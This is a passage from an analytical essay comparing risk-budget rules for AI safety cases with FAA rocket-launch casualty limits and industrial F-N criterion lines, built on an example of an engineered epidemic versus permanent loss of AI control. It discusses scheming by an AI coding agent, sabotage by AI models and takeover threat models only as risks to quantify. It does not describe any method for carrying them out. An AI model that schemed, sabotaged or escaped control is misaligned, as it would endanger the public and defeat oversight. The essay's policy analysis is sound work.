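Clymer and colleagues call the items on their list "unacceptable outcomes", which suggests a more fundamental defence of the rule. If society cannot accept any of them, ranking them may seem pointless or even distasteful. Similarly, if either of two losses would bankrupt a company, it has good reason to minimise the chance of bankruptcy and little reason to care how large its unpaid debts would be.

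But an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people leaves more than 99.9% of humanity alive. Although it would be one of the worst events in modern history, humanity would recover. The bankruptcy comparison only works when neither outcome allows recovery, as with two routes to permanent loss of control.

Outcomes called unacceptable still need to be ranked, because a 0.1% budget allows some chance of each. Developers have limited money and time for safety work, and the rule affects how they spend them. A developer might face a 0.05% chance of each threat and be able to afford only one of two new safeguards. The first cuts the chance of the epidemic to 0.02%, and the second cuts the chance of losing control to 0.03%. By the probability-only measure the first is better, because it lowers the total to 0.07%, compared with 0.08% for the second. But the first would prevent an average of 750 deaths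 a year, and the second would prevent 1.64 million.

### Where one limit is good enough

A probability-only budget is probably still adequate if the average severities of the listed threats are within about a factor of ten of each other. For two epidemics that would kill 1 million and 10 million people, a 0.1% limit permits between 1,000 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, depending on how the developer splits it between them. By comparison, Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. With probabilities this uncertain, ignoring a tenfold difference in severity is unlikely to be the largest error in the safety case. A probability-only budget might therefore work for several kinds of biological attack, but it would not for the earlier case of a power-grid attack that kills 1,000 people and an epidemic that kills a million.

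The rule also works if a regulator fixes the worst threat's share first. Capping loss of control at one in a million a year limits its contribution to 8,200 expected deaths a year. The epidemic can take up the remaining 0.0999%, which adds about 2,500, so the total cannot exceed about 10,700. The highest permitted harm is then a little over four times the lowest, down from 3,280 times.

The cap almost entirely determines the result. Because the cap comes from a judgement about severity, the result is in effect a rule with two severity tiers. Showing that a system meets the cap is a separate problem. The lowest yearly rate among the forecasts for AI worldwide, about 0.04%, is 400 times the cap.

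### Top-level claims since 2024

Few recent safety cases have kept the form of the 2024 claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in a trial case about an imagined robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. The main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below one in 10,000, or about 0.04% a year. Unacceptable harm means a single death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, a far lower threshold than in the 2024 framework.

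Barrett and colleagues divide the budget equally at each step. They allot one in 20,000 to harms that involve human malice and one in 20,000 to harms that don't. They split the second half again, into one in 40,000 for scheming and one in 40,000 for mistakes. Each scenario goes to the branch of its dominant cause, so that the shares can be added without counting any scenario twice. But they give no reason for the equal shares, and the split doesn't depend on severity.

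The division of the risk budget also fails at the next level down. The agent could scheme by writing harmful code for the robots or by acting directly on the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues say they have not yet set shares for these two routes, but their claim about harmful code already uses the full one in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other route. They also list the lack of any derivation for the one in 10,000 target as an unresolved flaw. Their safety case is a draft meant to test a method, but it also shows that a budget can easily exceed its limit even when its designers are looking for mistakes.

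Other work limits expected harm instead of probability. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) claim that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant does not exceed a threshold T, measured for instance in deaths a year. To estimate this harm, they multiply the expected number of attempts by the average chance of success and the expected damage per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without the assistant. A threshold of 2,500 deaths a year would permit a 0.1% chance of the epidemic in the two-threat example, but only a one in 3.3 million chance of loss of control.

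However, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues did not apply it that way, because their safety case covers one class of misuse at a time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also recommends expected harm for misuse, but takes a different approach to the risks of AI that automates AI research. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates expected loss separately for misuse, for failures, and for harm from a system that works as intended. It requires developers who cannot put an upper bound on a risk to say so instead of entering zero.

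Many safety case claims contain no number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". Feakins and colleagues begin their example with the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Taken literally, that goal requires a zero probability of such an impact.

The largest published assessments from a developer are also in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, gives a separate verdict for each of four threats:

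| Threat | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concludes from these that risk is low for each threat and that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test. Severity is part of the reasoning, since a footnote compares the expected harm of sabotage with that of other threats to explain why sabotage is a priority. But the verdicts are given in words, so they can't be added up.

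They are also hard to audit one by one. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, with access to some non-public material, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the change would use a tenth of a 0.1% budget or exceed it.

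According to the same article, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The February report had listed such filters among the safeguards supporting its conclusion about known types of weapon.

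## Rocket launches in the United States: one limit on expected casualties

A budget that limits only probability leaves out how bad each outcome would be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, accounts for severity by limiting the average number of people a launch would hurt. Several hazards share that one limit, so it is a working example of an expected-harm budget.

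### Three limits become one

A failed rocket can hurt people on the ground mainly through debris, drifting toxic propellant, or the pressure wave from a distant explosion. The FAA used to limit each hazard separately to 30 in a million expected casualties per launch. A casualty is someone seriously injured or killed, and expected casualties are the average number per launch if the same launch were repeated many times. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three hazards together.

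The Air Force and NASA had adopted that figure in 2010, and the Air Force did so after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit. By law the FAA may regulate private launches only as far as safety requires, and it found nothing in the data to justify a stricter limit than the other two agencies used. The FAA also expected to grant fewer waivers, which would save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

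The safety record behind this decision is weaker evidence than it sounds. The FAA's Wilde (2019) noted in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* that no American space launch had hurt a member of the public. But 5,000 launches, each with an expected 100 casualties in a million, would produce half a casualty on average, so a record with no casualties is consistent with either limit.

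Nobody who commented on the proposal opposed pooling the hazards, but some objected to the rounding. The new limit has one significant figure, so a launch at 149 in a million rounds down to 100 in a million and passes. ACTA, a company that built tools for these calculations, complained that this in effect raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods of estimating its chance of failure on one mission gave results from under 2% to over 4%.

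### How to calculate expected casualties

An analyst multiplies the chance of each possible rocket failure by the average number of casualties it would cause, then adds up the results. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) gives a simplified formula for the casualties from debris. For each populated area, the analyst multiplies the number of fragments, the chance that each one lands there, the number of residents, and the chance that a fragment landing there seriously hurts a given resident.

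Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of breaking up near a town of 5,000 people. It would break into 500 pieces, each with a 1% chance of landing in the town, so five would land there on average. Each piece that lands there has a one in 5 million chance of hurting any given resident, so it would cause 0.001 casualties on average. The five pieces together would cause 0.005. Multiplying by the 1% chance of a break-up gives 0.00005 expected casualties per launch, or 50 in a million. The table adds two more invented failures.

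| Hazard | Chance of the failure | Average casualties if it happens | Expected casualties per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 1% | 0.005 | 50 in a million |
| Toxic release | 0.1% | 0.02 | 20 in a million |
| Blast | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10 in a million |
| Total | | | 80 in a million |

This launch would pass the 2016 rule. It would have failed the old one because of its debris risk, even though its total risk is below the 90 in a million that the three old limits added up to. The old rule would have required the operator to reduce the debris risk, whatever the cost. Under the pooled limit, the operator can make whichever reduction is cheapest, or accept more toxic risk in exchange for less debris risk.

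The hazards can be pooled because they are measured in the same unit, expected casualties. The blast is a hundred times less likely than the break-up but 20 times worse. In a budget based only on probability, it would make up less than 1% of the total chance of a failure, but it accounts for an eighth of the expected casualties.

Expected casualties is a crude measure because it counts a serious injury as much as a death. The FAA also limits each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million per launch, so an operator can't concentrate all the allowed risk on one household.

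Neither limit caps the yearly total. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*, the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts as many as 507 a year by 2036. If each operation used its full allowance, expected casualties would rise from about 0.02 a year to 0.05. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), an advisory group of industry and government members, considered an FAA idea for an industry-wide annual risk budget but could not agree on it. If an AI developer's budget applies to each model or each deployment, its total yearly risk is likewise uncapped.

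### Why an average was not enough

A limit on the average permits some very bad accidents if they are unlikely enough. A failure with a one in a million chance of hurting 90 people adds 90 in a million to the expected casualties, which is within the limit. When the FAA (2019) proposed its current rules, it wanted extra protection against "an unlikely but catastrophic event".

That protection is in section 450.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The version in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Safety criteria* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of the code), keeps the 1 in 10,000 limit. For each phase of flight, the operator must also protect people in areas it does not control in one of three ways:

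- use a system that can abort the flight, for example by cutting the engines or destroying the rocket
- show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened
- show that the vehicle has a good enough record of reliability

The second option uses conditional expected casualties, the expected casualties from a failure divided by the chance of that failure. This figure exceeds 0.001 for all three failures in the table, so the launch would need an abort system or a strong record even though it passes the pooled limit. The rule also requires a more reliable abort system if the figure is above 0.01.

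The FAA had two main reasons for adding this test. First, society is often less tolerant of one accident that hurts ten people than of ten accidents that hurt one each. Larson and Wilde (2021) call this "catastrophe-aversion" in *Workshop on AC §450.101-1 High Consequence Analysis*. Second, failure probabilities are usually the most uncertain part of the calculation, especially for new rockets. For a rocket with two successful flights and no failures, one standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice that. A conditional test assumes that the failure happens, so it doesn't require this probability.

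The FAA took the 0.01 threshold partly from aviation, on the principle that a rocket should be no more dangerous to people on the ground than aircraft passing overhead. Between 1982 and 2019, small aircraft in the United States had 12,644 fatal accidents, 117 of which killed someone on the ground, for an average of about 0.01 ground deaths per accident. An airliner crash kills about one person on the ground, but Wilde found only about three airline accidents per ten million departures. Even the most reliable rockets he considered failed about once in a hundred launches.

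The conditional test still averages over everywhere the debris might fall. A failure with a one in a million chance of hurting 1,000 people, and otherwise hurting nobody, would just pass. The FAA reduces this problem by recommending a separate calculation for each second of flight, so that the risk from a few seconds over a city is not averaged over a long stretch of flight. It also lets operators submit a casualty version of the F-N curve, which shows large accidents directly.

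The test has critics in the industry. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee says the test is virtually impossible to apply to vehicles returning from orbit, because their debris could fall over a wide area. The committee wants the FAA to instead require operators to show that high-consequence events are "extremely remote". That would make the rule depend again on the uncertain probabilities that the conditional test was meant to avoid.

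Neither threat in the two-threat example could pass a conditional test, since each would kill millions or billions of people if it happened. The developer would need either a reliable way to stop a failing AI system or a long record of safe operation. The developer could not build a long enough record, because in the FAA's own example it takes 87,000 flights without a failure to show, with only 50% confidence, that the failure rate is below about eight in a million. An AI regulator that copied this part of the launch rule would in effect be requiring a reliable way to stop a failing system.

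### A cap of 2,500 deaths a year

The pooled limit is easier to transfer. Suppose a regulator caps expected harm in the two-threat example at 2,500 deaths a year, the average toll if the epidemic takes up the whole 0.1% budget. If *p* is the yearly chance of the epidemic and *q* the yearly chance of losing control, the rule is:

2.5 million × *p* + 8.2 billion × *q* ≤ 2,500

Dividing both sides by 2.5 million gives *p* + 3,280*q* ≤ 0.1%. A given probability of loss of control therefore uses up 3,280 times as much of the risk budget as the same probability of the epidemic. If loss of control were the only threat, its probability could be at most about 3 in 10 million a year.

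| Share of the cap used by loss of control | Highest yearly chance of the epidemic | Highest yearly chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 |
| A tenth | 0.09% | 3 in 100 million |
| Half | 0.05% | 15 in 100 million |
| All | 0 | 30 in 100 million |

Under a limit on expected casualties, unlike the probability-only rule, a developer gains nothing by moving its budget from the epidemic to loss of control. To raise the chance of losing control by one in 10 million, it has to cut the epidemic's 0.1% probability by about a third.

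The cap doesn't determine how to divide the budget, because every row of the table allows the same 2,500 expected deaths. A developer would presumably choose the cheapest row to achieve, as a launch operator does with debris and toxic propellant. A regulator that prefers one row to another needs a reason other than expected deaths.

The exchange rate depends on the severity figures, which a regulator has to choose openly. If the regulator counts disempowerment without deaths as 100 million deaths, the rate falls to 40 and the highest permitted chance of loss of control rises to 25 in a million. That is a large change, but the limit is still much lower than the one for the epidemic.

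### Many small accidents or one large one

Expected harm doesn't depend on how deaths are grouped. Under the cap, 2,500 deaths every year count the same as a one in 3.28 million chance each year that everyone dies, though many people would consider the second much worse.

A good defence of neutrality is that it gives every life the same weight. Any rule that is stricter about large accidents has to accept more deaths in small ones. Suppose a regulator counts the square of the number of deaths. One accident that kills 1,000 people then weighs as much as a million accidents that kill one person each, so the regulator would let almost a million people die separately to prevent 1,000 from dying together. Weights that rise less steeply cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Regulators of hazardous industry express their aversion to large accidents with F-N criterion lines, and they face the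 same trade-off.

Human extinction is a special case because it also rules out recovery and future generations. A regulator can include that in the severity figure without changing the rule. If it considers extinction ten times as bad as the deaths alone, the exchange rate becomes 32,800 and the limit on losing control falls to about 3 in 100 million. This seems better than giving extra weight to all large accidents, because only extinction warrants it.

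### Dependence on the worst cases

Righetti's estimates of an epidemic's average toll run from 0.4 million to 4.5 million deaths, depending largely on whether he includes the rare, enormous ones. Under the cap of 2,500 expected deaths, the highest permitted chance of an epidemic is 0.06% using the largest average and 0.6% using the smallest. The limit therefore varies about elevenfold, largely because of how the estimates treat epidemics that have never happened.

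One response is to ignore events below some probability, as the FAA does when it sets insurance requirements. A launch company must insure against the largest loss it can reasonably expect, excluding losses to third parties with a probability below one in ten million. The cut-off is tolerable there partly because the federal government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to about $3 billion in 2016 dollars, whereas no payment could make up for a permanent loss of control. Under the same cut-off, a developer who put the chance of that loss at just under one in ten million could ignore it, although it would account for 820 expected deaths a year, a third of the cap.

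Another response is to demand a margin for error. The FAA wants 75% confidence that conditional expected casualties are below the threshold. This suits rockets, which have flight histories and well-understood debris, but the uncertainty about AI is much larger. The FAA allows launch estimates one significant figure because failure probabilities can be wrong by a factor of two. Forecasts of extinction from AI differ by a factor of about 800, so by the same reasoning they don't justify even one significant figure.

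Supporters of expected harm can fairly answer that a probability-only budget does not remove this uncertainty but only ignores it.

### When one threat swamps the rest

The most serious difficulty is that the worst outcome can make the other threats irrelevant to whether a developer meets the cap. The lowest of the forecast rates for extinction from AI, about 0.04% a year, implies 3.28 million expected deaths a year, about 1,300 times the cap. A 1% chance of the epidemic would add another 25,000, less than 1% of the total. A developer with these figures would exceed the cap whether it eliminated the epidemic risk or doubled it, so the cap would give it no reason to reduce that risk.

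It may be correct for loss of control to swamp the other threats. If it really is that likely, most safety work should go toward preventing it, and a criterion that hid this would be worse. But the estimate that makes it dominate is also the least reliable one.

A regulator can also use expected harm to rank safeguards, even when the total is far over the cap. Halving a 1% chance of the epidemic would save 12,500 lives a year on average, however many deaths the other threat adds. The regulator could therefore require any safeguard that saves enough expected lives for its cost, and use the cap only to decide whether the developer may deploy the system.

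A third option is to cap the severity figure. If every outcome above 100 million deaths counted as 100 million, the exchange rate would fall to 40, and loss of control would outweigh the epidemic by much less. But the rule would then treat the end of humanity as no worse than an epidemic that killed 100 million people and left about 99% alive. The probability-only budget has the same fault, but at a lower death toll.

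Swamping is a minor problem for rockets because their worst accidents are limited. If a large vehicle crashed on a major city, Wilde would expect multiple casualties and millions of dollars in damage, which is terrible but not billions of times worse than a smaller failure. Expected harm is probably a good way to divide a budget among AI threats that differ in severity about as much as rocket accidents do, such as cyberattacks and most epidemics. Permanent loss of control needs its own limit, for the same reason the FAA did not rely on its average alone.

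## Hazardous industry in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong: frequency limits that fall as deaths rise

American launch rules cap the average number of people a rocket would hurt and separately test for rare, severe failures. Regulators of chemical plants and fuel depots have tried to do both with one F-N criterion line, which sets a maximum frequency for each death toll. Koessler and colleagues observe that rules with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common across industries than rules with one pair, and a line is equivalent to an unlimited number of such pairs. The lines used in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong all require deadlier accidents to be rarer, but they differ by a factor of up to 10,000 on how often an accident may kill 1,000 people.

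### Britain's limit and Canvey Island

The British criterion sets a frequency limit at only one level of severity, accidents that kill 50 or more people. HSE regards the risk of such an accident as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies separately to each major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex next to a housing estate.

HSE took its limit from a ministerial judgement about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where homes are close to large industrial installations. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, the safety investigation there began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery, and HSE published the first report in 1978. Parliament discussed the findings, and after some improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An official advisory committee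 later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

HSE gives no slope and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend its point to other death tolls. A slope of −1 gives the line F = 0.01 ÷ N, because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. This line allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 1,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years.

HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and warns that this figure may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the set of British regulations on major accident hazards) says that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Instead, HSE asks companies to take the cheaper measures voluntarily, and expects larger improvements as old plants come to the end of their lives.

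### The Dutch line before and after 2024

The Dutch figures appear in Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a decree on hazardous sites in the official gazette. An authority that licensed such a site, or allowed building near one, had to compare the risk with three values:

- 10 or more deaths, at most once in 100,000 years
- 100 or more deaths, at most once in 10 million years
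- 1,000 or more deaths, at most once in a billion years

All three points lie on the line F = 0.001 ÷ N², so a tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold cut in frequency.

This line was never binding, though people often call it the Dutch limit. The decree does set a binding limit on individual risk. A person living near the site may face at most a one in a million chance per year of dying from an accident there. For large accidents, the authority only had to report how the site compared with the line, discuss possible safety measures and how well residents could escape, and consult the regional fire service. It could approve a site above the line if it explained why.

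A new Environment and Planning Act replaced these rules on 1 January 2024. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a network of safety specialists, the rules changed because an evaluation found that the F-N curve did not fit the way officials and citizens think about risk. Under the new law, "attention areas" around a site show where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet from a national centre of expertise in the Dutch fire service, says that the law no longer prescribes the F-N curve but still requires authorities to take into account the chance that ten or more people die.

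Local policy still uses the old line. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) calls for a calculation if a building plan could plausibly push the risk above it. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2026) keeps the same three points as a reference value. Plans above the line need a fuller justification that covers whether the project could go elsewhere and whether the company could make the hazard itself safer. If a second calculation with extra safety measures still puts the risk above the line, the city decides whether to accept it.

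Rotterdam also applies a limit ten times more lenient to each kilometre of road, railway, waterway or pipeline that carries dangerous goods. A 100-kilometre route therefore has 100 separate allowances.

### Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong uses two lines with an ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) region between them. The upper line on the Planning Department's graph starts at one in 1,000 a year for a single death and falls with a slope of −1 to one in a million at 1,000 deaths, where it drops vertically to one in a billion.

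Hung and Lee (2020), in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong*, attribute the drop to the city's density, which was 6,880 people per square kilometre of land in 2019. The government wanted to keep hazardous sites and crowded districts apart. Hung and Lee, who work for the Environmental Protection Department, consider an accident effectively not credible if its frequency is below one in a billion a year. The guideline therefore permits an accident that kills more than 1,000 people only if it is that unlikely.

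The interim guideline of 1990 already had the cut-off, and the current version dates from 1993. Hung and Lee report that every hazardous installation now complies. In 1987 about 83,000 people faced an individual risk above one in 100,000 a year from these sites, and by 2000 nobody did. The government moved explosives and oil depots and fitted safety equipment to chlorine stores. These numbers are weak evidence for the cut-off, because they measure individual risk, which a separate limit covers.

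Beyond 1,000 deaths, the Hong Kong rule is a probability-only budget. It allows one in a billion a year whether the accident kills 2,000 people or everyone on Earth. The limit also drops suddenly at 1,000 deaths, so an analyst who revises an expected toll from 990 deaths to 1,010 faces a limit 1,000 times stricter. That would matter little for the two-threat example, where both threats would kill far more than 1,000 people, but if a regulator put a similar drop at a few million deaths, epidemic estimates would fall on both sides of it.

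Any F-N curve also depends on which accidents the analyst includes. In 2002 Hong Kong approved a fuel depot for its airport. The hazard assessment had identified the sudden loss of all the fuel in a storage tank but left it unquantified as too unlikely. The owner of a nearby steel mill went to court, and in 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the permit. An AI developer writing a safety case may be similarly tempted to leave out loss of control, the threat with the least data.

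### How the slope divides up the harm

A straight criterion line has the formula F = C ÷ Nᵃ, where C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person and *a* determines how fast the permitted frequency falls as deaths rise. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − *a* log N, so the line has slope −*a* on logarithmic axes. With a slope of −1, every point on the line has the same product of frequency and deaths (Høj, *F-N Criterion lines*). Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, notes that the same slope in American dam guidelines means a constant expected loss of life.

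The area under an F-N curve equals expected deaths because F is cumulative. An accident that kills 40 people once in 1,000 years adds 0.001 to F at every N from 1 to 40. Those 40 strips of 0.001 add up to 0.04 deaths a year, which is the accident's frequency times its death toll.

Suppose a site's curve runs exactly along the limit line. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill between N₁ and N₂ people contribute C × ln(N₂ ÷ N₁) expected deaths a year, where ln is the natural logarithm, so every tenfold band adds the same amount, about 2.3 × C. With a slope of −2, they contribute 2C × (1/N₁ − 1/N₂), so each tenfold band adds a tenth as much as the band below it.

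| Deaths in the accident | Expected deaths a year, British line with slope −1 | Expected deaths a year, Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.023 | 0.0018 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.023 | 0.00018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.000018 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.0000018 |

Under the Dutch line, 90% of the permitted deaths come from accidents that kill fewer than ten people, and the total can never exceed 0.002 deaths a year, however large the worst accident is. The British line has no such ceiling, and each tenfold increase in the size of the worst possible accident permits another 0.023 deaths a year. This hardly matters for a chemical plant, because the number of people living nearby limits the death toll, but for AI the tenfold increases can continue up to the population of the world.

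### A separate budget at every severity

A criterion line can start from the budget in the two-threat example. If the line passes through 0.1% a year at 2.5 million deaths, its slope determines the limit at 8.2 billion deaths.

| Slope | Highest yearly chance of 8.2 billion deaths | Expected deaths a year at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 8.2 million |
| −1 | About 3 in 10 million | 2,500 |
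| −2 | About 9 in 100 billion | 0.8 |

The flat line represents the probability-only budget. With a slope of −1, the limit for loss of control is 3,280 times lower than the limit for the epidemic, which matches the ratio of deaths. With a slope of −2, it is about 11 million (3,280²) times lower.

Because F counts accidents that kill N or more, the limit at 2.5 million deaths covers both threats together. If *p* is the yearly chance of the epidemic and *q* the yearly chance of losing control, then *p* + *q* must stay below 0.1%. The limit at 8.2 billion deaths applies to *q* and to any epidemic that kills everybody. Suppose, as in one of the earlier variations, that one engineered epidemic in 3,280 killed everybody. Under a slope of −1, a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic would then use up its entire limit at 8.2 billion deaths, leaving nothing for loss of control. A line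 therefore sets one budget at each level of severity, shared by every threat pathway that can reach that level.

Frequency limits that fall as deaths rise solve the main problem with the probability-only rule. A developer can't allow more risk of loss of control by accepting less risk of an epidemic, because the limit at 8.2 billion deaths is fixed. An expected-harm cap does allow that trade, but the developer must cut the probability of an epidemic by much more than it raises the probability of loss of control.

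The line also works better when one threat far outweighs the others. If the chance of losing control were 0.04% a year, the lowest of the forecasts when converted to a yearly rate, the developer would exceed the slope −1 limit at 8.2 billion deaths by a factor of about 1,300. But that chance would use only two fifths of the 0.1% allowance at 2.5 million deaths, so a regulator could still check whether the epidemic fitted into the remaining 0.06%.

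In return, the line permits more expected harm. If a developer uses both limits in full under a slope of −1, each threat accounts for about 2,500 expected deaths a year. The total of 5,000 is twice the cap considered for the launch rules. Adding threats at every severity in between could raise the total to about 22,700. A regulator who wants to limit the total has to cap it separately or draw the line lower.

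### Extending the real lines to millions and billions

The chemical industry's lines give limits far below 0.1%. The table extends each line to the two severities in the example, using a slope of −1 for Britain.

| Deaths | Britain | Netherlands | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million, falling to 1 in a billion |
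| 2.5 million | 4 in a billion | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in a billion |
| 8.2 billion | 1.2 in a trillion | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 in a billion |

The example's 0.1% chance of an epidemic is 250,000 times higher than the British line allows. The Dutch limit would allow such an epidemic about once in six quadrillion years.

These figures don't prove that AI developers face absurdly loose standards, because nobody in either country was deciding how often a technology may kill millions. HSE derived its point from one industrial area and will not vouch for it even for dams, and 2.5 million deaths is 50,000 times the toll at which it set the limit. The Dutch decree gave three points, the highest at 1,000 deaths.

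At death tolls this large, the limit also depends almost entirely on the slope, which HSE did not specify. The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 10 × N, which is 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, 25 million at the epidemic's toll and 82 billion for loss of control. A smaller disagreement about how to treat a fire that kills 50 people therefore becomes an enormous one about extinction, for reasons unrelated to extinction. Hong Kong's line is stricter than Britain's on the epidemic but about 800 times more lenient on loss of control, because it stops falling at very high death tolls.

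No analyst could show that a real system meets the lowest of these limits. In Hong Kong, an analyst would not count events with a frequency below one in a billion.

The comparison does at least show that, in all three places, officials who considered accidents that kill hundreds of people wanted the chance of one to be far below 0.1% a year. Anyone who proposes accepting a 0.1% risk of millions of deaths needs to explain why, for example because AI offers benefits that a chemical plant doesn't, or because the 0.1% covers a company's entire output and not one site.

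A better starting point would be a risk society already lives with. HSE values the F-N technique partly because it allows industrial accidents to be compared with natural disasters. Natural pandemics could provide a benchmark for engineered ones, but loss of control has no natural equivalent.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

The best-known criticism of criterion lines is that they can lead to inconsistent judgments. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that regulators should drop them and minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents with each outcome scored by how bad it is.

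Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, divide the site's F by the permitted F at every death toll and call the largest ratio the intolerability of the system. A site passes if this ratio is 1 or less. Gemeente Rotterdam calls the same quantity the "exceedance factor".

Evans and Verlander's first complaint is that one extreme point settles the verdict and the rest of the curve is ignored. Take a line of F = 1 ÷ N, with unrealistically high frequencies to keep the arithmetic simple. Site A has one possible accident, which kills ten people and happens 0.11 times a year. Its ratio is 1.1, so it fails. Site B has three possible accidents:

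- one death, 0.81 times a year
- ten deaths, 0.081 times a year
- 100 deaths, 0.009 times a year

Its curve is at nine tenths of the limit at each of the three death tolls, so it passes. But site B kills 2.52 people a year on average, and site A only 1.1.

They consider incoherence the more serious complaint. If two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable, since only the description has changed. Evans and Høj test this with two systems against the same line. One has a ten-death accident 0.1 times a year, and the other has a 100-death accident 0.01 times a year. Each has a ratio of exactly 1.

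If the two systems are treated as one, the permitted frequency doubles to 2 ÷ N, because each system adds its own allowance of 1 ÷ N. The combined frequency of ten or more deaths is 0.11, against a limit of 0.2, and that of 100 or more is 0.01, against a limit of 0.02. Two systems that are each at the edge of what is tolerable therefore become one system that reaches at most 55% of its limit.

If both frequencies were a tenth higher, each system would have a ratio of 1.1 and fail on its own. Together they would have a ratio of about 0.6 and pass, so an operator could get both approved by filing a joint application.

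AI companies could do something similar. Suppose one developer's only risk is a 0.1% yearly chance of causing the epidemic, and another's is a 3 in 10 million chance of losing control. Under a slope of −1, each is exactly at its limit. If they merge and the regulator adds their allowances, the new company appears to use only half of its budget, although its models have not changed.

Evans and Verlander's alternative doesn't have this fault, because the expected harms of separate systems can be added together. Each system in the original pair has one expected death a year against an allowance of one, and the combined system has two against an allowance of two.

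### How much the objection matters

Holding the merged system to the original line instead of a doubled one does not resolve the paradox. The merged system then fails, because its frequency of ten or more deaths is 0.11 against a limit of 0.1, although both of its parts passed. An operator therefore gains by splitting up its activities if the line is fixed, and by joining them if the limits are added together. No choice of line removes this inconsistency.

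Four years after the criticism appeared, HSE wrote that the method "is not without its drawbacks", but that, with few alternatives, it had proved a helpful tool if used sensibly. This is reasonable if the line only prompts further questions, as it does in Rotterdam, where a site above it gets a closer look and the city decides. Used this way, an inconsistent line sometimes wastes an analyst's time or occasionally misses a case. The same inconsistency would be much harder to defend if the line automatically determined whether an AI system could be deployed.

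The objection also assumes that regulators want to minimise average harm. Some want to limit the likelihood of harm at every level of severity, whatever the average. For them, the test is right to fail a system at its worst point, especially if that point is the end of humanity. A developer with almost no other risks should still fail if its chance of losing control of its AI is too high.

Expected disutility also has the weaknesses of an expected-harm cap. It needs a severity figure for extinction, and one unreliable probability can dominate the sum. A criterion line needs the same estimates, but a bad one affects less of the result. If the estimated chance of losing control is wrong by a factor of 100, the verdict on epidemics may not change.

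A regulator could limit the paradox by fixing in advance what the line covers, such as everything one company deploys in a year, and by publishing expected harm next to the curve. For sites A and B, the expected harm figures would at least make the odd result visible. Companies could still merge, so the regulator would also have to decide beforehand whether they can combine their allowances.

### Should large accidents count for more than their deaths?

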